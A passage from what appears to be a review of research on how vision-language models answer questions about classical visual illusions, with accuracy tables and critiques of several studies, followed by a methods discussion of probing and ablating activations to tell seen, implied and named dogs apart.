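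| Model | Original illusion | Altered illusion | Original control | Altered control | Ratio of drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 4% | 97% | 52% | 1.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 68% | 28% | 89% | 49% | 1.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 51% | 84% | 62% | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22% | 14% | 74% | 11% | 0.13 |

The last column shows the drop in accuracy for illusions divided by the drop for controls. GPT-5 lost 87 points on the illusions and 44 on the controls, a ratio of 1.97. It seems to have given the memorized standard answer even when the picture changed. A ratio near 1 means only that accuracy fell by about the same amount for both kinds of picture, so it doesn't show competition between perception and memory, as Sun and colleagues suggest. The ratio for Qwen2.5-VL-3B is low partly because it got few of the original illusions right, so its accuracy had little room to drop.

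The controls are also an imperfect measure of what a model can see. GPT-5's accuracy on them fell from about 70% to 25% as the alteration became stronger, even though stronger alterations should be easier to see.

The researchers plotted embeddings, or internal vectors, from two Qwen models and found that the larger one, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, clearly separated the different strengths of alteration. Yet it answered only 18% of the altered illusions correctly, so its activations contained some information about the change that didn't determine its answers. The plot doesn't show that the activations represented the difference in size, since any change to the pixels might separate the vectors.

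The researchers also told the models to ignore what they knew and compare carefully. On size illusions, GPT-5's accuracy rose by 64 points for the altered figures and fell by 84 for the originals. Sun and colleagues take the rise as evidence that the model could see the difference once the instruction suppressed its memory. A simpler explanation is that the instruction changed the model's default answer from "same" to "different", which would raise its accuracy on altered figures and greatly lower it on the originals even if the model used the picture no better than before.

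In *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025) used fake illusions, in which the disc that looks larger really is larger. In one setting, GPT-4o described both the real and the apparent sizes correctly for 75% of genuine illusions. For the fakes corresponding to those successes, it described both correctly only 14% of the time. When it failed, it usually still called the discs equal. In a test with 52 people, the most common answer was right for every fake.

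These studies tested older models and asked about a figure's real properties, sometimes without asking about its appearance. Watanabe (2026) varied the question more systematically in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*. He drew 300 new images of 25 illusions and asked about each in eight ways, from stating a false fact to naming the illusion and giving the true answer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, each with thinking on and off, gave 460,800 one-word answers.

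When Watanabe asked which line was actually longer, the models rarely gave the illusory answer: 13% of the time for Haiku without thinking and 3% or less in the other settings. When he asked which line *looked* longer, they went back to the illusory answer, giving it 71% to 89% of the time even after he had told them the truth.

Watanabe also reversed each figure so that the illusion favoured the other side, to check whether a model was simply biased towards answering "top". When Sonnet with thinking named a side after being told the truth, it named the illusory one 85% of the time, whereas a fixed bias towards one side would give 50%. Its answers therefore depended on the picture, but not necessarily on seeing an illusion. A model could detect which way the arrowheads point and repeat what people say about such lines. Watanabe accepts that his data can't separate these explanations.

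The correct answers about real length are also less informative than they look. Watanabe included real differences of 10% only in controls without the elements that cause the illusion, and most settings detected them easily. In the illusions, the lines were always equal. A model could therefore pass both tests by outputting "same" whenever it recognises a Müller-Lyer figure. Sun and colleagues designed their altered illusions to detect this, and the newer models should have to pass them too.

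The Kanizsa triangle results show most clearly why it is risky to infer what a model perceives from its answers. Models reported a triangle in 90% to 100% of cases when the notches faced outwards, where people don't see one. Sonnet reported a triangle more often for this control than for the real illusion. It did better with the Ehrenstein figure, in which people see a bright disc in the empty centre where the lines stop. With thinking on and a neutral question, its rate of illusory answers was 80 percentage points higher for the illusion than for the control. Both figures involve illusory contours, so success on one doesn't show that a model represents such contours in general. Neither result shows whether the encoder's activations contain an edge.

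### What to do when a probe for "dog" fires

Suppose a researcher has trained a probe to detect dogs in a model's activations. A user uploads a photograph of a park bench with a lead tied to it and a bowl of water underneath, and asks, "What is the dog doing?" The probe fires. This may be because the photograph contains a dog, because the lead and bowl suggest one, or because the question contains the word "dog".

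The table shows what should happen if only one of these produces the signal.

| Test | Visible dog | Dog implied by the scene | Dog named in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a matched photograph without the dog | Probe goes quiet | No change | No change |
| Remove the lead and bowl | No change | Probe goes quiet | No change |
| Replace "dog" in the question with "animal" | No change | No change | Probe goes quiet |
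| Find where the probe first fires | Encoder or image positions | Encoder or image positions | At or after the word "dog" |
| Train the probe only on visible dogs | Should fire | May fire | May fire |
| Remove the "dog" signal and check the answer | May change | May change | May change |

The three sources can combine. A visible dog might already push the probe to its maximum, so removing the lead would make no difference, even if the lead alone would make the probe fire. The researcher should therefore run all eight combinations of dog, context and prompt. Photographing the same scene with and without the dog is also better than erasing the dog with an editing program. Editing may leave a dog-shaped patch of grass, and a restoration network fills the hole with content that is likely given its training data.

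Where the researcher reads the activations matters as much as how the probe was trained. In the design that Chen, Tan and Shen describe, a probe on the encoder can't respond to the prompt. If it fires for the empty bench, the cause is something in the photograph or a fault in the probe. A probe at the answer positions can respond to the photograph, the question and any words the model has already written. Averaging the scores over the whole sequence would lose this distinction.

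Changing the prompt and switching off a network's feedback connections are different interventions. If a probe no longer detects a dog when the researcher switches off feedback, then feedback was necessary for the signal. But the image may still have contained a real dog, which feedback helped the network to recognise in poor light.

Timing is also limited as evidence of where a signal comes from. In a brain, a dog signal that begins before the photograph appears must come from something other than the photograph. A signal that begins afterwards is ambiguous, because the lead is also visible from the start and could have prompted it. In a vision-language model, the order of positions serves the same purpose as time. If the probe detects no dog until the model has written "The man is walking his", the sentence is a likely source of the signal. But the earlier layers may have represented the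 dog in a form the probe can't detect.

Ordinary photographs of dogs often include leads, so the probe's training set of visible dogs should include dogs without leads and leads without dogs. If the probe still fires when a dog appears only in the prompt, the model uses some of the same activity for seen and mentioned dogs. Neurons in the epilepsy patients showed the same overlap. The overlap is evidence of shared content, so the researcher can't use it to determine whether the dog was seen or mentioned. A second probe, trained to separate the two cases, might show which it was.

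Removing the signal tests whether the model uses it. If a vector u of length 1 is the direction that the probe reads, the researcher can replace the activations a by

a − (a · u)u

If a = (3, 4) and the probe reads the component along u = (1, 0), removing that component gives (0, 4) and leaves the rest unchanged. The researcher then asks, "Is there a dog in this photograph?" and, separately, "If a dog ran past, what might it knock over?" Answering the second question requires the idea of a dog, but not a claim that one is there.

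If the first answer changes from "yes" to "no" and the second stays sensible, the later layers were probably using the signal as information about the photograph. If both answers stop making sense, the direction may represent the general concept of a dog, or removing it may have damaged the model. Removing random directions of similar strength would help distinguish these two explanations. If neither answer changes, the model may not use the signal, or it may have another copy elsewhere.

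Given the photograph of the empty bench, one model outputs that there is a dog, but no longer does so when the researcher removes the signal. On the use-based view, this model has misperceived the scene, even though its encoder may have represented the bench, lead and bowl correctly. In another model, the probe fires just as strongly, but the model's output is that no dog is visible and that the lead suggests one is nearby.
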